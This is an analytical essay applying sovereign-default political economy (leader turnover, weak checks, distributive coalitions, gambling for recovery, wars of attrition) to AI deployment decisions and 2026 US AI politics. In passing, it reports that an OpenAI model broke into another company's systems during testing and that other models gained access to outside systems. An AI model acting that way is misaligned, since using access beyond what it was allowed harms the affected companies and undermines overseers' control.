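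*Heterogeneous Borrowers in Quantitative Models of Sovereign Default* (Hatchondo, Martinez and Sapriza, 2007) models a country where patient and impatient governments alternate in power. A change from a patient government to an impatient one can trigger a default, but this is likely only if politics has been fairly stable and the economy is weak. Stability matters because lenders who expect a patient government to last will lend it a lot at low interest rates. If an impatient government unexpectedly takes over, it inherits more debt than it is willing to repay. Where governments change constantly, lenders charge higher interest rates for that risk from the start, so such a large debt never builds up.

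This model also weakens the link between default and the state of the economy, which would help explain the defaults in good times that Tomz and Wright found. In a model by the economist Scholl, a change of government can cause a default even when nothing has gone wrong in the economy. The two models differ on whether default requires a bad economy, so a forecaster should not rely heavily on either.

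Recessions can make leaders more short-sighted. *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2017) assumes that leaders are more likely to lose office when the economy does poorly. A recession then makes the debt harder to repay and also makes the leader care less about the future, so default risk varies more than it would if the economy did not affect leaders' chances of staying in office.

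### Weak checks on the leader

The number of people a leader has to satisfy also affects the choice. Azzimonti and Mitra (2022), in *Political Constraints and Sovereign Default*, point out that the money freed by a default is split more ways when more legislators can block the decision and demand a share.

For instance, suppose a country has ten regions, and a default would free 12 for the government to spend but cost each region 3. The country as a whole would lose 18, however the 12 is divided. A president who needs the support of only three regions can give each of them 4, so each gains 1 overall. If the president needs six regions, each gets 2 and loses 1 overall, so they no longer have a reason to support the default.

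*Sovereign Default and Tax-Smoothing in the Shadow of Corruption and Institutional Weakness* (Azzimonti and Mitra, 2023) models how corruption can lead governments to default. Leaders in the model buy support with favors such as permits, subsidies and bribes. Governments that need few supporters borrow more, spend the money on favors, and then default in bad times, when new loans are expensive and higher taxes are no longer feasible. Azzimonti and Mitra call this a political default. In their simulations, leaders accept moderate reforms but reject checks as strong as those in rich countries, even though citizens would benefit from the stronger checks.

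The cross-country record is consistent with this. *Clientelism, Institutions, and Sovereign Default* (Azzimonti and Mitra, 2026) compares 26 developed and 25 emerging economies from 1994 to 2023, using an index of how well courts, legislatures and oversight bodies constrain the executive. The developed countries had stronger checks and more debt (70 percent of output against 45), but they defaulted less often (an average frequency of 0.26 percent against 2.57). The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison proves little. Within emerging economies, stronger checks also went with lower interest spreads, mainly where the checks had been weakest. The paper describes this as a correlation, since an economic crisis can also weaken a country's institutions.

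More surprisingly, defaults vanished and spreads fell almost to zero in their simulation of an autocracy. The ruler governed with the smallest possible coalition and no risk of losing power, and everything else matched their model of Argentina. The ruler gave supporters more than twice as much as governments did in the emerging-market version, but paid for it mainly with taxes. A leader who ignores most of the population may still protect the country's credit, provided they expect to remain in power to use it, though real autocrats are rarely as secure as the simulated one.

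### Chief executives and officials

The rule also applies to an unsafe deployment if G is the developer's own average gain from releasing the model early and a is the chief executive's share of that gain. Suppose, as in the first example, that an early release costs the company 11 on average. A hired chief executive with a = 0.1 who expects to lose the job if a rival gets ahead loses 1.1 through the company but gains 2.5 in job security, and so will release the model. A founder with the same fears but a = 0.3 loses 3.3 and gains 2.5, and so will wait.

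Large shareholdings therefore make executives less likely to sacrifice the company to save their own careers, but such holdings do not reduce the danger to people outside the company.

Some executives have publicly estimated that danger to be high. In an October 2023 podcast interview, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 percent. These estimates do not all describe the same event. People can also revise such views quickly, so a forecaster should record the date of each estimate.

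Someone who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and keeps building may not be putting private gain first, because such estimates cover AI as a whole and the rule uses only the risk that one decision adds. Suppose that holding back a model would lower a chief executive's chance of keeping the job by 25 percentage points. If the release alone added 20 points to the chance of catastrophe, the executive would hold back if they considered catastrophe more than 1.25 times as bad as losing the job. If it added a tenth of a point, they would hold back only if they considered catastrophe more than 250 times as bad.

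Most people would presumably rate everyone dying as far more than 250 times worse than losing a job, so a career motive of this size can't fully explain the release. An executive who goes ahead probably also believes that the added risk is even smaller, that the benefits are enormous, or that a rival would release a similar model anyway. For the public, an added risk of a tenth of a percentage point is still large, because it amounts to about 8 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

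For a government official who can approve or block a deployment, the timing of the harm may matter more than its size. Suppose approval causes the country an average loss of 11, regardless of when the harm appears, and the official bears a hundredth of that. Holding office is again worth 10. Superiors want the model released, so the official has a 90 percent chance of keeping the job after approving it and an 80 percent chance after blocking it. If any harm would appear only after the official has moved on, approving is worth 0.89 more to the official than blocking. If the harm would appear while the official is still in charge and cut the chance of keeping the job to 45 percent, approving is worth 3.61 less than blocking.

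The same reasoning applies to AI races. A minister who funds a hurried state project can take credit for it this year, while an accident may not happen until a successor is in office. An official who would take the blame for any accident may be too cautious and block a model that is worth releasing.

### Measuring the private stake beforehand

Critics can fairly object that private stakes can explain any choice after the fact. An analyst can say that a president who defaults wanted to please voters and that one who keeps paying was afraid of losing office. In the first example, the leader keeps paying if the chance of surviving a restructuring is 0.2 and restructures if it is 0.7, so an analyst who picks that number after seeing the choice can fit either one.

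This explanation is circular unless the forecaster estimates the leader's personal stakes before the decision, from independent evidence. For a head of government, useful evidence includes the date of the next election, whether the leader can run again, opinion polls, and who ran up the debt. For a chief executive, it includes shareholdings, who can dismiss the executive, and whether those people care more about safety or about falling behind. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. An estimate based only on the board's formal powers would have greatly understated his job security.

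If elections drive default decisions, defaults should cluster at particular points in a leader's term, but the 57 defaults by elected leaders show no such clustering. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect, and different leaders might prefer to default at different points.

Rough estimates are often enough. In the first example, a forecaster who puts the leader's chance of surviving a restructuring between 0.1 and 0.3 can predict the gamble with some confidence, because the whole range is below the switching point of 0.34. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 includes the switching point, so the rule is consistent with either choice and the forecaster should rely on base rates instead.

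## Domestic groups that push for or against the costly choice

Cutting food subsidies to pay bondholders hurts shoppers, while defaulting to keep food cheap hurts bondholders. Gill quotes an early version of this distributive account from the political scientist Jeffry Frieden, who wrote in 1989 that foreign debt often causes domestic conflict because of the "important redistributive issues" it raises. On this account, a government does what suits the groups it needs to stay in power, and the country's total gain or loss matters only as far as those groups feel it.

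### Who pays when a government repays

Suppose a government can either repay its debt by cutting food subsidies, or default and keep food cheap. The invented figures below are what each group would gain or lose from a default, compared with repayment.

| Group | Most bonds held at home | Most bonds held abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Savers and banks | −10 | −2 |
| City consumers | +4 | +4 |
| Exporters | −1 | −1 |
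| Nation | −7 | +1 |

A government that depends on city consumers defaults whether most of the bonds are held at home or abroad, while one that depends on savers and exporters repays in either case. If most of the bonds are held at home, default is economically dominated because it costs the nation 7. If most are held abroad, repayment is economically dominated because the nation gives up a gain of 1. The distributive account can therefore explain both needless defaults and needless repayment.

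The losers may fail to buy off the winners because their promises to pay aren't credible. If the bonds are held at home, savers could pay city consumers 5 to accept repayment. Consumers would then get 5 instead of 4, and savers would lose 5 instead of 10. But the payment would come through subsidies and taxes that run for years, and consumers have little reason to trust a promise that savers could break once the crisis was over. Dominated choices are probably most common where nobody can enforce such a promise.

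In *Debt, Development, and Democracy* (1991), which covers five Latin American borrowing countries, Frieden argued that people lobby hardest when they cannot easily move their wealth to another use. A factory owner has to fight for a favorable policy, while someone with money in the bank can send it abroad.

In *Hungry for Change* (2016), Cameron Ballard-Rosa applied the distributive account to dictatorships. A dictator doesn't need votes but may fear riots in the capital, and expensive food is a common cause of riots. Dollars paid to foreign creditors can't buy imported grain. Ballard-Rosa found that autocracies with large urban populations and heavy reliance on imported food were more likely to be in default. This correlation fits the idea that rulers protect the people who could overthrow them, though such countries also differ from others in many other ways. *The Political Economy of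 Sovereign Default* also uses governments' need for loyal supporters to explain why some default on small debts while others keep paying large ones.

Roos instead emphasizes the politicians and officials whom lenders trust. They become more valuable to a government when it is short of money and needs new loans. Roos calls this their "bridging role". As Gill summarizes the argument, these elites keep the debt payments going as long as they can attract foreign credit and keep control of financial policy. Pressure from creditors who jointly withhold credit, and from official lenders who attach conditions to new loans, also supports them.

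Ballard-Rosa's crowds and Roos's financiers push in opposite directions, so a forecaster has to judge which group could hurt the government more, and sooner.

### Ecuador, 2008

President Correa of Ecuador had campaigned on putting social spending ahead of debt payments. In July 2007 he appointed a commission to audit the country's debt, and in November 2008 the commission reported that earlier governments had taken on much of it illegitimately. The government then withheld an interest payment of about $31 million, though it had the money to pay. On December 12, Correa announced that Ecuador would not pay.

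The default covered two bonds with a face value of about $3.2 billion, while Ecuador kept paying a third bond. In April 2009, days before a presidential election, the government offered to buy back the defaulted bonds, and it ended up paying 35 cents on the dollar. Holders of about 91 percent of the defaulted bonds accepted within weeks. Correa won the election in the first round.

The bondholders who took the loss were mostly abroad and could not vote in Ecuador. The treasury saved more than $300 million a year in interest, which Correa could spend on his supporters. Creditors also did not act together, which weakened one of the pressures Roos describes. But Ecuador did not sell bonds to international investors again until 2014. In the meantime it borrowed heavily from China, partly against future oil deliveries, so later taxpayers bore some of the cost.

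Correa's default fits both the distributive account and the view that he defaulted on principle well. His voters wanted both the money and the gesture, so the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Argentina, 2014

After its default in 2001, Argentina persuaded the holders of about 93 percent of the debt to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. A few investment funds refused and sued for full payment. US courts ruled that Argentina could not pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid these funds, and in June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

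Argentina sent $539 million to a bank in New York for the holders of the new bonds, but the court stopped the bank from passing it on. The government would not pay the hedge funds, and Argentina defaulted on the new bonds when the grace period ended on July 30.

President Cristina Fernández presented the refusal as a defense of the nation against foreign "vultures". *Political Costs of Sovereign Default* (Smith 2018) describes how the slogan "Patria o Buitres" (homeland or vultures) put the opposition on the defensive, and quotes an *Economist* report that the strategy had raised her poll ratings. This was unusual, because in Smith's data on 55 governments from 1984 to 2012, defaults on foreign-currency debt tended to go with a fall in the government's popularity. Fernández had a foreign opponent to blame and was fighting over debts that earlier governments had run up.

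The government also had a legal reason to refuse to settle. Until the end of 2014, a clause in the new bonds entitled their holders to any better terms that Argentina voluntarily offered the funds. Officials warned that a settlement could cost many times the amount of the judgment. The government still did not settle after the clause expired, which suggests that the clause was not its only reason. But by then, other creditors with similar claims had made a settlement more expensive.

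Holders of the new bonds, some of them Argentine, waited more than a year and a half for their interest. The default also hurt businesses that needed dollars or foreign loans, though strict currency controls were already hurting them. Fernández could not run again in 2015, and her party's candidate narrowly lost to Mauricio Macri, who had promised to end the dispute. Macri drew much of his support from business and farmers, who wanted access to credit and an end to the currency controls. Within five months of taking office, his government had sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and paid about $9.3 billion to creditors who had held out.

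The debts and court rulings were largely the same under both presidents, but the governing coalition was different. Argentina is therefore better evidence for the distributive account than Ecuador, which had no comparable change of government.

### Greece, 2015

In 2015, Greece owed most of its debt to other euro-area governments, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity, won the January election. Ten days later, the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as ordinary collateral, which left Greek banks dependent on emergency loans.

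In June the creditors offered more money in return for higher taxes and pension cuts. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum and urged voters to reject the terms. The ECB then refused to increase its emergency lending, and the government closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On June 30, Greece missed a payment of about 1.5 billion euros to the IMF.

On July 5, 61 percent voted against the creditors' terms. Eight days later, Tsipras agreed to a new program that was at least as strict in many respects. More than 30 Syriza legislators refused to support it, and it passed parliament with opposition votes. Pensioners received less, consumers paid higher sales taxes, and some limits on moving money lasted until 2019. The official creditors avoided a large loss, and savers kept their deposits in euros. Tsipras called another election for September and won it.

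A forecaster who relied on the referendum would have predicted the wrong outcome. Polls at the time showed that large majorities of Greeks wanted to keep the euro, so many people must have voted against the terms without wanting to leave the currency. After the ECB capped its support for Greek banks, they probably could not have reopened without a deal or a new currency. Tsipras had majority support for rejecting austerity, but not for leaving the euro, which was the likely result.

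In Roos's account, the election removed the politicians whom creditors trusted, but the creditors could still act together and attach conditions to their loans. A government's domestic coalition therefore matters less when outsiders can quickly harm the coalition's own members.

### The groups around AI in the United States

Decisions about the speed of AI development also divide costs and benefits unevenly.

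| Group | What it stands to gain or lose | What it mostly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and many AI companies | Returns on models and data centers | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| China hawks | The US lead over China | Fast development and limits on chip exports |
| People near planned data centers | Electricity bills, water and farmland | Limits on construction |
| Workers who fear automation | Jobs and wages | Protection from job losses |
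| Safety advocates and some developers | Protection from a catastrophe | Required testing and a slower pace |
| Members of Congress | Their seats | Whatever their voters and donors reward |

These groups had already clashed over state laws in 2025. Much of the industry wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for several years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from a budget bill. In December President Trump gave the industry part of what it wanted by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

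The industry itself is split over regulation. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent on opposite sides in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

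American public opinion leans toward restraint. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, about 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But nearly as many said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Like the Greeks who rejected austerity but wanted to keep the euro, many Americans hold two preferences that may conflict.

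Anger about data centers is also different from worry about unsafe models. A family that fears a higher electricity bill may have no view on how long OpenAI should test a model. A government can answer such a complaint without slowing AI. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). In the terms of the debt example, the winners offered to compensate the losers. Residents have reason to doubt such a promise if they can't enforce it, and the pledge did not end the opposition.

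Still, blocking data centers could slow AI by limiting the computing power available for training. How much it would slow AI depends on whether companies can build them elsewhere.

### David Sacks's case against slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced models. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed its general direction the same day. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, spent the day arguing against them.

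According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sacks mainly argued that slowing down would let adversaries without such safety concerns catch up. He also questioned the companies' motives. If they really wanted a slower pace, he argued, they could slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not slow down, he wrote, the public would know that their call for a slower pace was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control) or an election-season stunt.

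The argument about China is stronger than the argument about motives, and Amodei accepts much of it. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead those in authoritarian countries. If the lead is six months, a three-month delay would leave the United States ahead, while a nine-month delay would put China ahead by three months. The dispute is largely about how long the lead is, how much a short delay would improve safety, and whether China would agree to limits that each side could check.

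Challenging a company to slow down alone is a weaker test of its sincerity, because it may want everyone to slow down and still expect to lose if it does so by itself, as in Tan's race. Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November, which makes the test more informative but shows only that the company was willing to accept a limited loss. Sacks has a fair point that established companies often benefit from expensive rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. That is a reason to examine each proposed rule, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary.

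Limits on chip exports appeal to both sides of this dispute. China hawks want them to protect the US lead, while Amodei wants them partly because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. A tighter export rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the White House is moving toward racing or restraint.

### From "hoax" to the White House Accord

The Trump administration took some steps toward oversight before September. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their release. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and Trump had shelved the order less than two weeks before aides persuaded him to sign. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing, Trump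 said the administration was weighing further controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz (2026), *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

Trump's language hardened after the lab leaders called for a slower pace. On September 13 he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The next day he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the fear that AI would destroy the world (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026)). He also described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026)). At the United Nations on September 22, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to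 control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)).

A week later, and five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

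- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behavior, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to test the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them.

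The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

The Accord gave nearly every organized group something with little immediate sacrifice. Companies and investors avoided regulation, and China hawks avoided a slowdown. Safety advocates got a public commitment to outside audits, and Trump could tell voters he had acted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. These different readings suggest the Accord left the main dispute unsettled.

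It is hard to know how much the election contributed to the agreement. The companies had recently disclosed several incidents in which their models gained access to outside systems, and these might have led to an agreement even without an election. But members of both parties had reason to be seen acting. Berkowitz reported in mid-September that legislators were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced systems.

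On the day of the Accord, Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centers and said technology companies would contribute to local communities. He planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. But on November 19, after the election, he still warned against robust regulation that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)).

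Trump's language changed more over these months than his policy did. In July he was open to controls, in mid-September he called the danger a hoax, and two weeks later he signed a safety agreement. Throughout, he supported data centers and a lead over China and preferred voluntary promises to binding rules. A forecaster who revised a prediction about federal regulation after every statement would have changed it several times with little reason.

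### What the midterm elections showed

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Chow attributes part of their success to anger over data centers (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won governorships long held by Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Ten states held 41 local votes on restricting data centers, and by Stan's count, 40 of those votes went against the data centers.

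The votes on data centers are clear evidence of local opinion, but the measures probably reached the ballot where opposition was already strong. National exit polls avoid that problem. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, so the issue changed fewer votes than the opposition might suggest. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

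The super PAC results are weaker evidence about safety policy. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, and the money spent against him may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

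After the primaries, the AI networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

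Super PACs can make their influence look larger by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. The clearest example in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, is the cryptocurrency industry, whose political strategy the AI groups had copied. Candidates backed by the industry's main network won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Forecasters should therefore judge influence by results in competitive races and ignore overall win rates.

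The election gave supporters of restraint more power in Congress, but not enough to pass a law alone. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Governors and local councils can act sooner, though mostly on construction, electricity and water. Voter pressure is therefore likely to affect where companies build before it affects which models they release.

### Pressure within China

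The comparison with China is much less certain because China has no competitive elections or open campaign spending to measure. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar debate about stopping. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes the Chinese position as supporting cooperation but refusing to treat AI governance as a contest that China must not win. An official position is not good evidence of what different groups inside the country want.

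Ballard-Rosa's work suggests that such groups may matter. For example, Chinese leaders may worry about unemployment among educated young people in the cities, which could make them cautious about automation but could also make them want faster growth from AI. The government already requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, so it can restrain companies when it sees a political danger, but this requirement is weak evidence of whether it would delay a more capable model.

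The US and China have taken at least one small step together, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Amodei (2026) welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can help with an accident without requiring either country to slow down.

### Signs of which way the pressure is pushing

In the United States, investors and China hawks have helped keep federal rules light, while voters and safety advocates have made it harder for politicians to ignore the risks. The following signs would help a forecaster judge which side is gaining.

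| What to watch | Sign of pressure toward racing | Sign of pressure toward restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Federal legislation | A law overrides state rules and requires little testing | A law requires audits or allows officials to delay a release |
| Government access before release | The 30-day period shrinks or exemptions grow | The period grows or the government can block a release |
| The Accord | Companies miss audits without consequences | Auditors publish findings, or Congress makes the controls binding |
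| Data centers | Federal officials override local limits | States with many data centers pass strict limits |
| Campaign money | Opponents of regulation win competitive races | Candidates attack rivals for taking AI money, and win |
| Polls | Support for safety rules falls when the question mentions China | Support holds up when the question mentions China |

Binding actions deserve more weight than speeches, especially when they hurt a group the government needs. If Trump signed a law that let officials delay a release by a major donor's company, that would be strong evidence of pressure toward restraint. Another voluntary pledge would be weak evidence, because the White House might welcome it whether it wanted to race or slow down.

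The same event can also be evidence of restraint on one question and of racing on another. If a state blocks a data center, a forecaster should lower the estimate of how fast computing power will grow there. But the developer may respond by releasing its existing models sooner to raise money, so the forecaster should not automatically lower the estimate of unsafe deployment as well.

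## Gambling for recovery and political deadlock

Governments often keep borrowing even when delay will make the eventual default or budget cuts more expensive. Some hope that the economy will recover before they have to choose. Others are deadlocked because each domestic group waits for another to give in and pay.

*Gambling for recovery* means taking a bet that is bad on average, because only a lucky result would rescue the decision-maker. In the debt literature, the term is "gambling for redemption", and it sometimes includes bets that make sense for the country too.

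### Borrowing until the economy recovers

Between 2010 and 2013, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain kept borrowing although investors charged them much more interest than they charged Germany. *Gambling for Redemption and Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Conesa and Kehoe, 2015) presents a model in which this can be a sensible choice. In the model, a recession cuts the country's output from 100 to 90, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that it ends for good. Tax revenue falls from 40 to 36, but the government must spend at least 30 on basic commitments. The money left for interest and everything else shrinks from 10 to 6, so the government has a strong reason to borrow.

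Each year the government decides how much new debt to sell and whether to repay the sixth of its debt that falls due. If it defaults, output is 5 percent lower forever. There is also a 3 percent chance each year that lenders panic and stop lending, which causes a default if the debt is large enough. The government's choices depend on how much it already owes.

| Debt when the recession begins | Government's best choice |
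|---|---|
| Below about 35 | Borrow up to 35, where a panic still would not cause a default |
| Slightly above 35 | Cut the debt to 35 |
| Higher, up to about 60 | Borrow up to 60 and wait for a recovery |
| 60 to about 70 | Cut the debt and wait |
| About 70 to 91 | Borrow up to 91 and wait |
| 91 to 104 | Default at once |

A government that gambles on a recovery can have good odds. If it owes 50, it would be safe from panics after a recovery, so it defaults only if the recession continues and lenders panic. The chance of that is 2.4 percent a year, compared with 20 percent for a recovery, so the recovery comes first about 89 percent of the time.

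The borrowing stops at 91 because, with any more debt, the government would have to default unless the economy recovered the next year. A 20 percent chance of recovery does not justify that risk when default is so costly. If default costs 10 percent of output, lenders trust the government with more, and the limit rises to 132. In a simpler version without panics, the government crosses the limit if the penalty for default is light enough, and defaults if the economy doesn't recover. Deeper recessions, better chances of recovery and longer-dated debt also encourage gambling, while a higher chance of panic discourages it.

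The government in this model cares only about its citizens, so its gamble is not economically dominated. Conesa and Kehoe offer the model as an alternative to the view that governments and lenders delude themselves before a crisis. They chose its numbers to illustrate the possibilities, so it doesn't show that Greece's borrowing was wise. Greece's long slump doesn't show that the borrowing was foolish either, because even with a 20 percent chance of recovery each year, one recession in three would last more than five years.

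Zwart (2026), in *Sovereign debt dynamics at the brink of default*, finds much less gambling after assuming, more realistically, that good times can end again and that default cancels only 30 percent of the debt. While lenders are optimistic, governments near the limit slow their borrowing and never cross it. Pessimistic lenders charge 8.6 percent interest instead of 2 percent on debt that looks risky. Facing such lenders, a government in recession that owes between about 49 and 52 percent of normal output borrows so much that it will default if the next year is bad too. Even this government borrows only what it could bring back under control after a good year. The risk is mainly a panic in Conesa and Kehoe's model and another bad year in Zwart's. Still, Zwart's result suggests that being close to default is weak evidence that a government will gamble.

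### Leaders who cannot afford to stop

The gamble can become a bad one for the country when the leader's job depends on it. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, apply this idea to war. Citizens know much less than their leader about whether a war is worth fighting, so they judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages reckless wars. But because peace would mean losing office, the threat also gives a leader a reason to continue a losing war that well-informed citizens would have stopped.

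*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) shows that leaders can have reason to gamble for recovery even when everyone is well informed. Suppose a war is heading for a result of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the leader will keep office only if the result is above 50. A new offensive has a 30 percent chance of raising the result to 60 and a 70 percent chance of reducing it to 0. The offensive lowers the average result from 30 to 18, but it raises the leader's chance of keeping office from zero to 30 percent. A leader heading for a result of 70 would reject the same offensive, because they would keep office without it.

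The main case is Germany in the First World War. By late 1916 German leaders expected to lose a long war. They also refused to offer workers political reform and feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. On January 9, 1917, they approved unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders expected to win and were willing to extend the vote to more workers, so they had less need to gamble.

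Goemans and Fey deliberately picked a case where a gamble may have been decisive, so the case illustrates their theory better than it tests it. The German navy had also predicted that submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months. Anyone who believed this could have thought the campaign was a good bet for Germany.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts similar behavior for a different reason. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they had before, and they often take risks to avoid a certain loss. Someone might choose a 60 percent chance of losing $200 over a certain loss of $100, even though the gamble loses $120 on average and no job is at stake.

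The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A leader who is gambling to keep office should stop if offered a secure way out, while one who cannot bear to accept a loss may continue. Goemans and Fey note that international relations scholars have struggled to identify prospect theory's reference point in advance, which makes the theory hard to test. It can be almost as hard to know how bad a result a leader can suffer and still stay in office.

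A change of leader may also end the gamble. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that leaders held responsible for a war have more reason to prolong it when they are losing, because they are more likely to be punished for the loss. Similarly, a new finance minister can restructure old debts without admitting a personal mistake.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

A *war of attrition* is a standoff in which each side delays a needed step, hoping the other will bear the burden. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses this idea to explain why countries put off budget reforms that everyone agrees they need. In the model, two groups must share a tax increase that would stop the public debt from growing, and the group that gives in first pays more than half. Until one gives in, the government borrows part of what it needs and raises the rest through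 inflation or other harmful taxes. Each group knows how much this hurts its own members but can only guess how much it hurts the other group.

A group gives in when

h × (2α − 1) = r × γ × (θ + ½ − α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | The chance per year that the other group gives in, given that it has not yet done so |
| α | The share of the new taxes that falls on the group that gives in, between ½ and 1 |
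| r | The interest rate |
| γ | The share of government spending, including interest, that harmful taxes cover during the standoff |
| θ | The harm to the group per unit of these taxes, beyond the money it pays |

The left side is the expected gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the cost. The size of the debt does not appear because it raises both sides equally.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, harmful taxes cover half of spending, and θ is 1. If the loser will pay 75 percent of the new taxes, a group holds out as long as it thinks its rival has more than a 3.75 percent chance per year of giving in. If the loser will pay only 60 percent, that chance must be above 11.25 percent for the group to hold out, so it gives in sooner. If the two groups will split the new taxes evenly, neither has a reason to wait.

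Some well-meant policies can prolong the standoff. If wages rise automatically with prices, for example, inflation hurts less and the groups can hold out longer. Relying more on inflation and less on borrowing can shorten the standoff by making it more painful.

The delay also depends on uncertainty. If both groups knew which of them suffered more, that group would expect to lose and would give in immediately. When neither knows, each can reasonably hope to win, and both suffer until one gives in.

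France in the 1920s is one of their main examples. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on consumption and Socialists wanted a tax on wealth, so parliament rejected the plan and did nothing for 18 months. Inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. Parliament passed a conservative tax bill in 1924, but the left won the election that spring and then argued among itself about the wealth tax. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilized the budget in 1926, after two more years of turmoil, with a program much like the one he had proposed in 1924. Delay was economically dominated for the country, although each side could have had good reason to expect to win.

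*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested the war of attrition theory on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to stabilize their budgets during a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The finding about crises is weak support, since almost any theory predicts that governments act in a crisis. The findings about new and strong governments fit the theory better, because an election can settle which side has lost. The finding about constraints complicates Azzimonti and Mitra's finding that stronger checks on leaders go with lower default risk, since the same checks may prolong a deadlock.

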